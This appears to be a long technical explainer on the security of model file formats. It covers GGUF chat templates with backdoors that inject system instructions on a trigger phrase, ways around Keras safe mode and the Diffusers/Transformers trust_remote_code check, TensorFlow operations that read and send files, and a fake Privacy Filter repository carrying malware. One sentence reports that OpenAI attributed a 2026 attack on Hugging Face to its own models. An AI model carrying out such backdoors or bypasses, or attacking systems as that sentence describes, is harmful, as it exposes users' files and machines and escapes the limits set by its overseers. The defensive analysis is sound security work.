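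A user can quickly spot an added block by comparing a file's template line by line with the one the model's original developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. They doubt it would work across a whole hub, because many people change templates for good reasons and the tool would flag all of those changes too.

Reviewing every template by hand seems manageable, because the 1.8 million GGUF files counted had only 3,130 distinct templates. At five minutes each, one person could read them all in about 260 hours, and after that the Hub would need to review only new ones. Reviewers could still miss a well-disguised backdoor, and an attacker could overwhelm them with harmless variations.

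Fogel and colleagues also propose an automatic scanner. It would look for templates that go through the messages, test the user's words against a fixed phrase and then add a system instruction. timdedid's template fits this pattern, but Mir2k's probably doesn't, because it added its instruction to every conversation without a trigger phrase. An attacker who knows the pattern can also disguise it.

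*Canary*, a web page, reports 24 malicious templates and no false positives in a scan of 185,000 GGUF models. The count may be higher than Düzgün's because the scan also covered templates that suppress content. The page is anonymous and undated, so it is hard to give the figure much weight.

When Fogel and colleagues published their paper, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running local models, had committed to fixing the problem. Reports about the November malware published up to December 2 mention the removals but no change to the Hub's scanning or to any loader.

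Users can already avoid using the template in a downloaded file. ThreatRoundup recommends starting the model with a separate, reviewed template, which llama.cpp allows through a command-line option. This keeps the file's author from adding text to the conversation, but the user then has to obtain and maintain a second file, which GGUF was designed to make unnecessary.

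## ONNX, SavedModel and Keras files, which store the computation as a graph

Safetensors and GGUF files don't include a model's calculation, which for a new design may come as Python code written by a stranger. A computation graph can replace that code with a list of operations, such as multiplying two tables, and the tensors that pass between them. The software that runs the model has its own code for each operation, and the file only determines which operations run and in what order.

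ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open standard for moving such graphs between programs. SavedModel is TensorFlow's graph format, and Keras has a format that describes a model as a graph of larger units called layers. ONNX's standard operations can't access anything outside the model, while the other two formats are much less restrictive.

### Checking one layer

The digit-scoring layer from the safetensors example multiplies an image's 784 numbers by a table of weights, then adds a bias to each of the ten scores. With the table turned on its side, the graph looks like this:

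```
input     x: [1, 784]
weights   W: [784, 10]
          b: [10]
node 1    h = MatMul(x, W)
node 2    y = Add(h, b)
output    y: [1, 10]
```

A node is one use of an operation. The checker keeps a list of the tensors defined so far, which at first contains x, W and b. At each node, it confirms that the inputs are on the list, applies the operation's rule for types and shapes, and adds the output to the list.

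| Step | Test | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| MatMul | x has 784 columns and W has 784 rows | h: [1, 10] |
| Add | b has 10 numbers and each row of h has 10 | y: [1, 10] |
| End | y has the shape that the file declares for the output | none |

The ONNX specification's general rule for multiplying matrices is that inputs of shape [K, M] and [M, N] produce an output of shape [K, N]. The checker doesn't multiply the matrices or need to read any weights, so a backdoored weight matrix W would pass.

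If someone swaps two digits and gives W the shape [748, 10], the checker rejects the graph at node 1 because 784 does not match 748. A safetensors loader would accept the same table if its offsets enclosed 748 × 10 × 4 = 29,920 bytes, because the loader has no information about how the program will use the table.

The checker detects some mistakes late and misses others. If b had the shape [10, 1], Add would still work, because it stretches its inputs to fit each other, but it would produce a table of 100 numbers. The checker would detect this only at the end, when y did not match the declared output. If b had the shape [1], the graph would pass every test and add the same number to all ten scores.

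One pass is enough because of the order of the nodes. ONNX forbids a node from using the output of a later node, and no two outputs can have the same name. LeanDojo's *IR Graph*, which documents a graph format written in the proof language Lean, describes the ordering rule using numbered nodes, each of which can take inputs only from lower-numbered nodes. This rule excludes loops, because at least one node in a loop would have to take an input from a higher-numbered node. The program that runs the model can also use this order. Keras added a test for loops only in version 3.14.1, according to NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.14.1*, a copy of the library's release notes.

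ONNX files are less suited to checking during a download. They use Protocol Buffers, Google's general format for structured data, in which every field has a number and programs normally write the fields in numerical order. ONNX gives the nodes a lower number than the weights, and the weights a lower number than the declared inputs. A streaming checker would receive the nodes first but could not read the shape of x until all the weights had arrived. Protocol Buffers readers also skip fields they don't recognise, so those fields could contain hidden data.

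### What an ONNX checker can establish

Real graphs often specify shapes less fully than the example does. ONNX requires a shape for the main inputs and outputs, but the shape may give only the number of dimensions. A dimension can also have a name instead of a number. If x has the shape [N, 784], the checker can work out that y has the shape [N, 10] for any value of N.

Other shapes depend on the data. For example, one standard operation lists the positions of all the non-zero values in a tensor, and the length of that list isn't known until the model runs. The checker has to leave checking these shapes to the program that runs the model. By default, ONNX's own checker tests only the structure, but it also works out shapes if the caller asks for a full check.

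A valid graph can also use too much time or memory. ONNX has an operation that repeats a smaller graph, and the file can set a very large number of repetitions. A small file can also specify a huge tensor. When the shapes are fixed, a checker can calculate the tensor's size and reject it before the program reserves any memory.

Despite these gaps, a graph is much easier to inspect than Python. A reviewer can check every operation in the file against a list of permitted ones. The same test is weak for Python because of functions like `getattr`. ONNX defines a graph as a calculation without side effects, and none of its standard operations opens a file or starts a program. The developers of scikit-learn, a Python library for traditional machine learning, call ONNX their "most secure solution" for saving models, as Digregorio and colleagues note. But conversion to ONNX keeps only what the model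 needs to make predictions, and many scikit-learn models have no converter.

ONNX also allows custom operations. The file names the set each one belongs to, and a program must support the whole set or reject the model. The code for these operations is usually native code, and the user has to install it separately. An ONNX file therefore can't contain its own code, but a repository can include a library with instructions to install it, which creates the same problem as `trust_remote_code`.

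Custom operations also limit the checker, which usually has no rule for the shape of their output and so can't test the nodes that depend on it. The ONNX project planned documents that would describe each operation set to other programs, but knows of no software that processes them.

A model's author can avoid native code by defining a new operation as a small graph of existing ones, which a checker can inspect like any other graph. However, ONNX lets the program that runs the model replace this definition with its own operation of the same name, so the checker may approve a definition that never runs. The replacement comes from the user's own software, so the likely result is a wrong answer rather than an attack.

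### TensorFlow operations that reach outside the model

TensorFlow has a much larger set of operations than ONNX, and some of them read files, write files or use the network. Developers need these to feed training data to a model, but a SavedModel file can contain them too. A scanner can easily look for operations with names like ReadFile, but operations that can read files and exist for another purpose are harder to detect.

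In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2025) of the security company Palo Alto Networks used a language model to search the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0 for such operations. The language model had four tools. One identified functions that TensorFlow saves as part of a model. Another classified functions by whether they could read a file, write a file, send data or receive data. The other two looked up the official documentation and searched the web for undocumented uses.

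The language model then wrote a report with example code for each function. The code did not always work, so the researchers recommend that a person check it. They published seven hand-verified examples: two that read files, two that write them, two that send data and one that receives it. One of the writing operations is meant for printing messages, and one of the sending operations for debugging.

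Nabeel and Starov also built two demonstrations around a model that multiplies its input by five. One sends a private file to the attacker, and the other downloads malware. Both do some of their work through `tf.py_function`, which calls a Python function in the running program. TensorFlow doesn't save that function's code with the model, so the demonstrations as printed would probably fail on another computer. Nabeel and Starov say the Hub's scanners miss some attacks of this type, but they didn't measure how many.

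In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found 1,083 functions that an older version of TensorFlow, 2.15.0, saves with a model. They used language models to sort the functions by what they can do. Most presumably do ordinary arithmetic. The researchers used 20 of the functions to build four attacks, which leaked a file, revealed the user's internet address, ran code and gave the attacker access to a command line. Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and ModelScan detected none of the attacks.

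The four attacks show that the scanners had no complete list of risky operations, but because they were designed to avoid detection, they don't show how often scanners fail in general. The attacks also worked for another group, Digregorio and colleagues, who ran all four in 2026 to test their monitoring tool. The tool detected every attack while the model was making predictions, not while it was loading, so a test that only monitors the loading of a SavedModel file would miss them.

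As a defence, Nabeel and Starov propose having a language model check the graph for suspicious sequences, such as listing a folder, reading a file and sending data, but they did not test this. A fixed list of permitted operations would be simpler and harder to evade. Unlike a pickle file, a SavedModel graph draws on a finite set of operations, which somebody could review once for each TensorFlow release. The list would block some legitimate models, though, because one of the seven operations reads a table from a text file, and language models made with TensorFlow use it to load their vocabulary.

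### Keras, Lambda layers and safe mode

Most layers in a Keras model come from Keras itself, so the file needs only their names and settings. But a Lambda layer can contain Python written by the model's author. Keras saves the compiled code in the file, and loading the model can run it.

In 2023, Keras 2.13 added a setting called `safe_mode`, on by default, which makes the loader refuse .keras files that contain such code. CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) described the danger in earlier versions as CVE-2024-3660 and advised users to upgrade. It also warned that the check did not cover models in older formats, such as HDF5.

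Google did not consider this a vulnerability, because TensorFlow's security policy already equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code. CERT doubted that everyone who downloads models knew about the policy and published its warning anyway.

Safe mode blocked the code in Lambda layers, but a Keras file can also name classes for the loader to import. In 2025, Digregorio and colleagues found that the loader would accept an ordinary Python function as a layer, even one that starts other programs (CVE-2025-1550). Keras 3.9 therefore limited imports to a short list of modules, mostly its own.

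The researchers got around this list with a Lambda layer that contained no code and only referred to functions in the permitted modules. One of those functions switched safe mode off, and another then loaded a second model without protection (CVE-2025-9906). The Keras developers responded by making Keras accept only objects of types it is designed to save, and by blocking several of its own functions. Kellas and colleagues had left open whether a similar attack could defeat PickleBall.

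The gap in HDF5 files that CERT had described also remained. Keras ignored the safe mode setting when it loaded these files and gave no warning (CVE-2025-9905). Google's security team declined to fix this and told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", but the Keras developers fixed it in version 3.11.3. That version also fixed a flaw that let a layer for wrapping PyTorch models run an attacker's code despite safe mode, according to Averlon's *CVE-2025-49655*.

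More vulnerabilities were reported in 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-1462 Detail* describes a Keras layer that could load a separate SavedModel file even in safe mode. The attacker's graph would run when the model made a prediction, so a Keras file could do anything TensorFlow's operations can do. NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2* lists the fix, along with a ban on HDF5 weight files that link to other files. Version 3.14.1 extended the ban to older HDF5 models.

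In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) reported that the original Lambda check mistakenly treated the setting as off when it had not yet been chosen. The mistake affects programs that rebuild a single layer from its settings or copy a model. Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* lists every 3.x version before 3.15.0 as affected and rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10, while OSV lists only version 3.14.0 and rates it 8.8. Both scores seem high for someone who only loads files in the usual way, because the setting is on by default in that case, according to TensorFlow's *load model* documentation.

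The Keras developers therefore still repair safe mode whenever someone finds a way around it, while Google's security team advises people not to rely on it. Users seem to trust it more than either position justifies. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models how comfortable they would be running each of several short loading scripts. Their average comfort was 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. The number of participants worried about malicious code fell from 44 to eight. For PyTorch's `weights_only`, comfort rose only from 5.9 to 7.0, although that setting is far more restrictive. The sample was small, but the word "safe" probably explains part of the difference.

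Scanners don't reliably tell harmful Lambda layers from harmless ones. In the same study, two of the Hub's scanners flagged Lambda layers that did nothing, and one of them passed a .keras file whose Lambda layer opened a command line. Many people also haven't installed the fixes. After Keras 3.9 came out, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases.

### ONNX's 2 GB limit and external weights

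A Protocol Buffers file can't be larger than 2 GB, according to ONNX Runtime's *Working with Large Models*. At two bytes per weight, a file that size holds about a billion weights, while Qwen3-8B has eight billion. Larger ONNX models therefore store their weights in separate files that the main file references.

ONNX's *External Data* lists the parts of a reference. For the table W in the example, it might look like this:

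```
location: "weights.bin"
offset:   "4096"
length:   "31360"
```

The location is a path relative to the folder that contains the model. The offset should be a multiple of the computer's page size, usually 4 kB, so a program can map the weights into memory. A reference can also include a hash of the weights file, which helps detect a damaged or mismatched download but not an attack by the model's author.

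The arithmetic is as simple as in safetensors. The loader has to confirm that the offset and length aren't negative and that their sum, 4,096 + 31,360 = 35,456, is no more than the size of weights.bin. According to ONNX's *External Data Security*, a negative length could make the loader read the whole file, and a huge one could exhaust the computer's memory.

The path is harder to check because the file it leads to depends on the user's disk. An attacker can write a path that leads out of the model's folder to a private file, such as a password list, and the loader would read that file as weights. ONNX's standard operations can't send the contents anywhere, but the model could include them in its output. The danger is greatest for services that run models uploaded by strangers and return the results.

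ONNX has repaired its path check several times. HiddenLayer's *Path sanitization bypass leading to arbitrary read* (2024) reported a way around it in versions 1.4.0 to 1.15.0. A later flaw involved symbolic links, small files that redirect a program to another file. Corgea's *onnx Vulnerable to Path Traversal via Symlink* explains that the check tested whether the path led to a regular file, but the operating system followed links during that test, so a link to a private file passed. OSV's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) describes another symbolic-link flaw, which version 1.21.0 fixed.

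ONNX now resolves the whole path, including any links, and confirms that the result is inside the model's folder. It also rejects hard links, which give a file a second name and look like ordinary files. Another program could swap the file after the check but before the loader opens it. On recent versions of Linux, ONNX prevents this by having the operating system check the path and open the file in a single step. On other systems, it opens the file first and then confirms that it is the one it checked.

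Safetensors needs none of this because its offsets can only point inside the same file. Keras now takes a similar approach to vocabularies. Its lookup layers, which turn words into numbers, used to save only the path of a vocabulary file, but according to Keras' *Releases*, they now save the whole vocabulary inside the archive.

### Formats with fewer features

A format can avoid many of these problems by supporting fewer kinds of model. XGBoost, a library that makes predictions with large collections of decision trees, can save a model as JSON with no code in it. Digregorio and colleagues attribute this to the models' fixed structure. The library already contains the whole calculation, so the file only has to supply the trees. But the JSON file leaves out some training settings, and XGBoost's developers recommend pickle for keeping them.

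Formats for phones drop features mainly to save space and time. A compiler prepares the model in advance, so the phone needs only a small program to run it. MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers, has a compact bytecode that can also store graphs. All of these formats have verifiers, but the verifiers test different things.

| Format | What the verifier can check | What it can't judge |
|---|---|---|
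| LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite | positions stay inside the file, tensor sizes match their shapes, and every input exists before an operation uses it | custom operations that the app's developer has added |
| ExecuTorch, PyTorch's format for phones | the header and, in a fuller mode, positions inside the file | sections compiled for a particular chip |
| MLIR bytecode | operations have the right number and types of inputs, and no value is used before its definition | whether a valid operation is safe to run |

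LiteRT's verifier comes closest to the checker in the one-layer example, but it runs only if the developer chooses the loading function that calls it. LiteRT apps normally include only a limited set of operations. Developers can add many of TensorFlow's operations for models that need them, but this makes it harder to know what a file can do.

ExecuTorch can plan a model's memory use during compilation, which avoids many decisions on the phone. But its compiler may pass parts of the graph to a chip maker's software, which turns them into a block of data only that software can read. ExecuTorch's verifier can confirm that the block lies inside the file, but it can't check the calculation the block contains.

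MLIR's guarantees depend on which dialect, or set of operations, a file uses. StableHLO, a dialect for machine-learning models, has about a hundred operations with precise rules for types and shapes. Even StableHLO has an operation that calls outside code by name, so a cautious loader would have to reject that operation. Another dialect represents ordinary low-level programs that can write to memory, and MLIR's verifier, unlike WebAssembly's rules, doesn't confine them. A loader for untrusted models therefore has to check which dialects and operations a file uses, as well as whether the bytecode is valid.

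## Inference code shipped as ordinary programs

ONNX can replace a model's Python code only if ONNX's operations cover the calculation and somebody converts the model. Otherwise, developers usually distribute ordinary code with the weights. This may be Python in the model's repository or a compiled program with the weights attached. Either kind of code can normally do anything on the computer that the user running it can do.

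### How many models need a stranger's Python

Python files in a model's repository should run only if the user sets `trust_remote_code`. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) searched five model-sharing sites for repositories with such code. On most sites, they counted a repository if it had a tag for custom code or a file with a name that loaders look for.

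| Site | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The counts may include some models that work without the code, since one of the file names, `__init__.py`, is common in all kinds of Python projects. But even a small share of repositories can include heavily used models, such as the study's example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The number of new Hugging Face repositories with custom code also grew, from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

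The researchers then traced which functions could run while a model was loading, which cut the number of Python files to check from 128,487 to 67,009. They searched these files for security problems with three analysis tools. On Hugging Face, Bandit flagged 7.7 percent of the repositories, CodeQL 5.2 percent and Semgrep 4.6 percent.

Most of these warnings mean little. On Hugging Face, 78 percent of Bandit's findings were ordinary assertions, and 98 percent of CodeQL's were comparisons of secrets that could leak information through how long they take. A naming coincidence seems a more likely cause of the CodeQL warnings than the poor security habits that Siddiq and colleagues infer from them. Tools like these identify likely secrets by variable name, and in security software a "token" is often a kind of password. Language-model code constantly uses the same word for units of text. The coincidence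 could also explain many of the 10,097 passwords that Bandit reported.

Semgrep gave more useful warnings. It found 494 uses of `eval`, which runs text as code, and 1,557 places where PyTorch code relied on pickle. A repository can therefore provide its weights as safetensors and still load a pickle through its Python files.

The researchers also compared the files with 7,657 malware signatures. At least one signature matched in 7 percent of the Hugging Face repositories, but 83 percent of the matches were to a signature for a 3D drawing format. They found no clear evidence of malware. Several scanners used by Hugging Face flagged nothing in the code that runs during loading, but this is weak evidence that the code is safe because the scanners mainly inspect model files, not Python.

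As of October 2025, only Hugging Face had a documented system for scanning uploads automatically, and none of the five sites fully isolated custom code while it ran. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed contributions to its 16 repositories before publishing them, but this would hardly be feasible for two million. Hugging Face's verified badges confirm which organisation owns an account, not that anyone has reviewed its code.

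### What developers think the permission means

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions about `trust_remote_code` and the similar option in PyTorch Hub. Many users believed the option only let the library load metadata. Others confused it with choosing a revision, a fixed version of a repository. Pinning a revision keeps the code from changing after a review but doesn't make the code safe or give permission to run it.

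Some developers understood the risk and tried to avoid the option by copying the repository and editing its files, or by asking Hugging Face to add the model's code to its own library. Others had to avoid it because a hosting service or a public leaderboard banned custom code. These discussions show that some people who grant the permission don't know what they are agreeing to. The researchers found the discussions by searching for the options' names, so the sample can't show how common each misunderstanding is among all users.

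### The Diffusers flaws

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and sound, has about 7 million downloads a month. In July 2026, *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) described several ways a model loaded with Diffusers could run its own Python even though the user had not set `trust_remote_code`, the option that gives permission to do so.

Diffusers checked twice whether a model had custom code. The `download` function read the configuration and the list of files, and stopped if it found custom code and had no permission to run it. The main loading function then read the configuration again from the downloaded copy and determined which code to load. It did not repeat the permission check, so any custom code that `download` had missed would run. This was much like a parser differential, except that both readers were part of the same library.

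| Flaw | Severity | What `download` checked | What the loading function ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | whether anyone had asked for a custom pipeline (the code that connects a model's parts) | a file that it mistook for one |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | the configuration at the time of the first request | code named in a newer configuration |
| CVE-2026-44513, first variant | 8.8 | the files of the model's repository | a pipeline from another repository |
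| CVE-2026-44513, second variant | 8.8 | nothing, because the model was already on the disk | a pipeline from an online repository |
| CVE-2026-44513, third variant | 8.8 | nothing, for the same reason | custom code in the model's folder |

The first flaw involved `None`, Python's way of representing a missing value. If the user had not named a custom pipeline, the loading function turned `None` into text and looked for a file called `None.py`, which `download` did not treat as custom code. NVD's *CVE-2026-44827 Detail* lists version 0.37.0 as vulnerable.

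CVE-2026-45804 depended on timing. `download` fetched the configuration in one request and the rest of the repository in another, and each request asked for the latest version, so the repository's owner could change the configuration in between. Zaban and Shani put the gap at about 0.3 seconds, which is too short to target a particular person, but an owner could still hit someone by chance. If a repository had 50,000 downloads spread evenly over a day, one would start every 1.7 seconds, and each change would have roughly a one-in-six chance of hitting a user. Users who already had all the files on disk were not at risk.

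Hugging Face released version 0.38.0, which fixed the flaws, on May 1, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. Zaban and Shani, who had reported two of the flaws on March 19, date the release to April 30. GitHub Advisory Database's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026) explains that the permission check is now in the function that all custom code must pass through before loading. This design is better because the check now applies however the loader found the code. The full account followed on July 27.

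Transformers had similar problems in 2026:

- According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution*, a configuration file could run an attacker's code even with `trust_remote_code` set to false. The flaw (CVE-2026-4372) affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, which had an estimated 232 million downloads, but only on computers that also had an optional package called kernels.
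- Zaban and Shani found that some loading functions could fetch a newer version of the code after the user had agreed to run it. The library printed a warning and ran the new code anyway.
- CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a stranger's Python file before asking for permission. This was less serious, because the library still asked before running the file.

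Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026 through code that ran while its servers processed a malicious dataset. OpenAI later attributed the attack to its own models, which it had been evaluating with reduced safeguards. The attack used different flaws from those in Diffusers, but Zaban and Shani blame both on the same mistake of treating a repository's contents as passive data when some of them can run.

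### The fake Privacy Filter

A permission check in the loader does not protect a user who runs a malicious program directly. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. A repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter then copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy differed by telling users to download the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows, or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS.

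The Python script only appeared to load and train a model. Meanwhile, a function whose name suggested it verified checksums fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and secretly ran it. On Windows, this eventually installed a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private files. On other systems, the command failed silently.

The command was not in the repository, so the attacker could replace it without changing any file on the Hub. A reviewer who read `loader.py` could have noticed that it ran a downloaded command, but could not have known what the attacker would later replace that command with. Strict rules for the weights file would not have helped.

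The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed two patterns typical of automatic generation. The number of real victims is unknown, but the episode shows that popularity on the Hub is poor evidence of safety.

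Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories that another account had uploaded on April 24. Five of them had "GGUF" in their names, which might reassure someone who knows that GGUF files don't contain Python.

### llamafile, a model that is also a program

A compiled program can run without the user having to install Python or any other software. *llamafile*, which Mozilla started in 2023 and Mozilla.ai now develops, packs a language model and a copy of llama.cpp into one file that runs on most operating systems. The user downloads the file, marks it as executable and runs it.

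A llamafile begins with a script that also contains the headers of a Windows program. The compiled version of llama.cpp comes next, and the weights are in a ZIP archive in the same file. The file is a polyglot by design, meaning that Windows opens it as a program, Linux can start it as a script, and ZIP software opens it as an archive.

The ZIP part makes it easy to inspect the model. *Creating llamafiles* explains that the `unzip` command can list the weights and default settings without starting the program. A user can also extract the GGUF file and check it like any other. But these checks don't cover the script and the compiled code, which run first.

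The code packaged with a model can be malicious even if the model works normally. Protect AI's *Balancing Velocity and Vulnerability with llamafile* (2025) describes a modified llamafile whose opening script ran an attacker's commands alongside the model. The change got past integrity checks and might also have escaped virus scanners that look only at compiled code. Protect AI has an interest in such warnings because it sells a scanner for model files, but Mozilla.ai's own documentation gives a similar warning.

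A llamafile can limit its own access to the computer. According to *Security*, part of that documentation, a llamafile running as a server on Linux can answer incoming connections but can't open new ones, write files or start other programs. It can still read any file that the user can read unless the user turns on a further restriction. This sandbox is useful when a program written in good faith has a bug, for example in the code that reads GGUF files. An attacker who took control through such a bug would struggle to send out stolen data.

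Llamafile's sandbox is unavailable on Windows and macOS, and the program skips it when using a graphics processor or running in its default mode, which combines a chat window and a server. Because the program sets up the sandbox itself, a malicious author can remove it. For a llamafile from an untrusted source, Mozilla.ai recommends a separate sandbox, such as a virtual machine, which the file's author doesn't control.

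### How Encoderfile separates the payload

Mozilla.ai later applied the same idea to encoder models, which classify or compare text instead of writing it. The first version of its tool, Encoderfile, compiled each model into a new Rust program. According to *Encoderfile's New Format*, builds were slow and used a lot of memory, users had to install a compiler, and the finished file was "basically a black box". The current version attaches the model to a program that Mozilla.ai has already compiled.

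*Encoderfile File Format* describes four parts, in this order:

| Part | Content | What a recipient can check |
|---|---|---|
| Base program | native code, meaning instructions for the processor | whether it is identical to a program the recipient already trusts |
| Manifest | metadata, with the position, length and hash of each item that follows | whether the positions and lengths fit the file |
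| Model artifacts | weights in ONNX format, the tokenizer and other data | whether each item matches its hash and obeys its own format |
| Footer, 32 bytes | a signature that identifies the format, a version number, flags and the manifest's position | whether it points to a valid manifest |

The base program has to come first because the operating system looks for a program at the start of the file. An inspection tool therefore reads the last 32 bytes to find the manifest, then uses the manifest to locate everything else. As with tensorsafe, this is quick for a file on a disk, but a program that receives a plain stream has to wait for the end of the file.

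The `read_metadata` function in Encoderfile's Python package lists a model's name, type, labels and settings without running the model (*API Reference*). A stricter tool could apply the safetensors rule, rejecting any file in which the four parts don't account for every byte, and could also pass the weights to an ONNX checker.

Mozilla.ai's builder validates the model before it writes the file, which helps developers catch mistakes. This check doesn't protect a recipient, because an attacker can use a different builder or change the file afterwards. The hashes don't protect the recipient either, because an attacker can replace them along with the weights.

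A developer can also add code to the payload, as a script in Lua (a small programming language) that processes the model's output. `read_metadata` shows the script, so a recipient can read it or refuse any file that has one.

Mozilla.ai says that users want to know "What exactly is being executed?" The new format makes this easier to answer for the model and the script, but it doesn't show what the base program does. Unlike WebAssembly, native code has no general set of rules that a short program could check before the code runs. An attacker could attach a valid payload to a malicious program, and every check of the manifest, hashes and weights would pass.

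### A shared base program or a custom one

A recipient can avoid analysing the native code by comparing it with a known program. Mozilla.ai publishes base programs for two types of processor, each in a Linux and a macOS version, and the builder uses one of these unless the developer chooses otherwise. Because the manifest directly follows the base program, the comparison is short:

```
read the footer and find where the manifest begins
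take every byte before that point
calculate the hash of those bytes
accept only if it matches a published base program
```

An attacker can't defeat this check by writing a false position in the footer, because the tool would then hash too many or too few bytes and the hash would not match. If the hash matches, the code that starts when the user opens the file is the published program. One careful review of that program could therefore cover every Encoderfile built on it, whoever made the model.

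The recipient still has to trust that Mozilla.ai compiled the program from the source code it publishes. A reproducible build lets the recipient check this, because anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets exactly the same bytes. For example, users of the Briar messaging app can use Briar's *Go Reproducer* to confirm that some of the app's components come from the public source code without added backdoors. Mozilla.ai names the Linux system it uses for builds in the Encoderfile documentation, but does not promise there that its builds are reproducible.

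Developers can also supply a custom base program, and sometimes must, for instance to support an unusual processor or an older version of Linux. The format is the same, but the recipient can verify much less.

| Base program | What a comparison can establish | Whom the recipient still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published, with a reproducible build | the program is the published one and comes from the public source code | the people who wrote and reviewed the source code |
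| Published, without a reproducible build | the program is the same one that other users have | also whoever compiled it |
| Custom, with source code and a reproducible build | the program comes from that source code | the developer, unless someone reviews the changes |
| Custom, without these | nothing about what the program does | the developer entirely |

llamafile has only an informal version of this comparison. Mozilla.ai asks people who publish llamafiles to state which release they used, so that others can verify where the program came from. An attacker can of course name an official release and upload something else, so the statement helps only if somebody makes the comparison.

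Even an exact match doesn't mean the program is safe to use with every payload. The same base program reads every model that people attach to it, and a bug in its ONNX or tokenizer code could let an attacker use a malformed model to take control of the program.

If the base program is identical to the official one, though, the user has no reason to get it from a stranger. Protect AI recommends running Mozilla's official llamafile program with a separate GGUF file. Windows users already have to do this with large models, because Windows can't run programs bigger than 4 GB. Encoderfile users can similarly download the ONNX model and attach it to the official base program themselves, which takes less than a second. They lose the convenience of a single download, but the stranger no longer supplies any native code.

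## WebAssembly, a code format that is checked in one pass

WebAssembly, or Wasm, has the checkable rules that native code lacks. A compiler turns a program written in C, Rust or another language into a module, which is a file of instructions for a simple imaginary processor. A host program, called the embedder, checks these instructions, translates them for the real processor and runs them. Every major web browser is an embedder, as are standalone programs such as Wasmtime. If a model's author shipped the inference code as a Wasm module, a recipient could check that code about as mechanically as a safetensors header.

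### Sections, in an order that suits streaming

A module begins with a signature and a version number, and the rest is a series of sections. According to WebAssembly's *Modules*, a chapter of the specification, each section has a one-byte number for its kind, then its length, then its contents. If the stated length doesn't match the contents, the module is malformed. These are the main sections, in file order:

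| Section | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | the kinds of function in the module, by their inputs and results |
| Import | everything the host has to supply |
| Function | the type of each function |
| Memory | the size of the module's memory |
| Export | the functions and other items that the host can use |
| Start | a function that runs automatically, if there is one |
| Data count | the number of data segments |
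| Code | the instructions of each function |
| Data | segments of bytes to copy into memory, such as constants or weights |

The format stores each function's type near the front of the file and its instructions much later. When the code section starts to arrive, the embedder already has the type of every function, so it can check a call to function 500 before that function's instructions arrive. It can also check different functions on different processor cores, because checking one never requires the instructions of another. W3C (2025) lists this parallel checking as a design goal, along with single-pass checking and streaming. Instructions can also refer to data segments, which come after the code, so the file gives the number of segments (the data count) before the code.

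A module can also have custom sections, which may contain any bytes. They don't affect how the module runs, and errors in them must not make it invalid. An attacker could hide a program in one, much as Mir2k hid a trojan after the last tensor of a GGUF file. But each custom section has a name and a length, and a recipient can delete them all without changing what the module computes.

### The validation algorithm

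Wasm instructions take their inputs from a stack and put their results back on it, as pickle's instructions do. The validator goes through the instructions in order and keeps a stack of its own, which contains types instead of values. The types include `i32`, a 32-bit whole number, and `f32`, a 32-bit number with a fractional part. WebAssembly's *Validation Algorithm* gives the rules in pseudo-code. In simplified form, the ones needed here are:

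```
local.get x    push the declared type of variable x
f32.mul        pop f32, pop f32, push f32
f32.add        pop f32, pop f32, push f32
i32.mul        pop i32, pop i32, push i32
```

The validator rejects the module if a rule requires a pop and the stack is empty or has the wrong type on top.

A function that receives three `f32` numbers, a, b and c, and returns a × b + c needs five instructions and an end marker, nine bytes in all. Neural networks spend most of their time on this calculation, multiplying an input by a weight and adding the product to a running total.

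| Instruction | What the validator does | Type stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `local.get 0` | looks up the type of a and pushes it | f32 |
| `local.get 1` | does the same for b | f32, f32 |
| `f32.mul` | pops two f32, pushes one | f32 |
| `local.get 2` | looks up the type of c and pushes it | f32, f32 |
| `f32.add` | pops two f32, pushes one | f32 |
| `end` | pops the declared result, one f32, and confirms that nothing is left | empty |

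Changing one byte can turn the third instruction into `i32.mul`, which multiplies whole numbers. After the first two instructions, the stack still holds two `f32` values, but `i32.mul` requires an `i32` on top. The validator therefore rejects the module at that instruction, without having run any of it.

A real processor would not detect this mistake. Memory stores the number 1.0 as 32 bits that equal 1,065,353,216 when read as a whole number, and native code can multiply those bits as either kind of number. In this function the mistake would only produce a meaningless result. Using a number as a reference to a function would be much more useful to an attacker, and the same kind of rule prevents a module from doing that too.

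### Why one pass is enough

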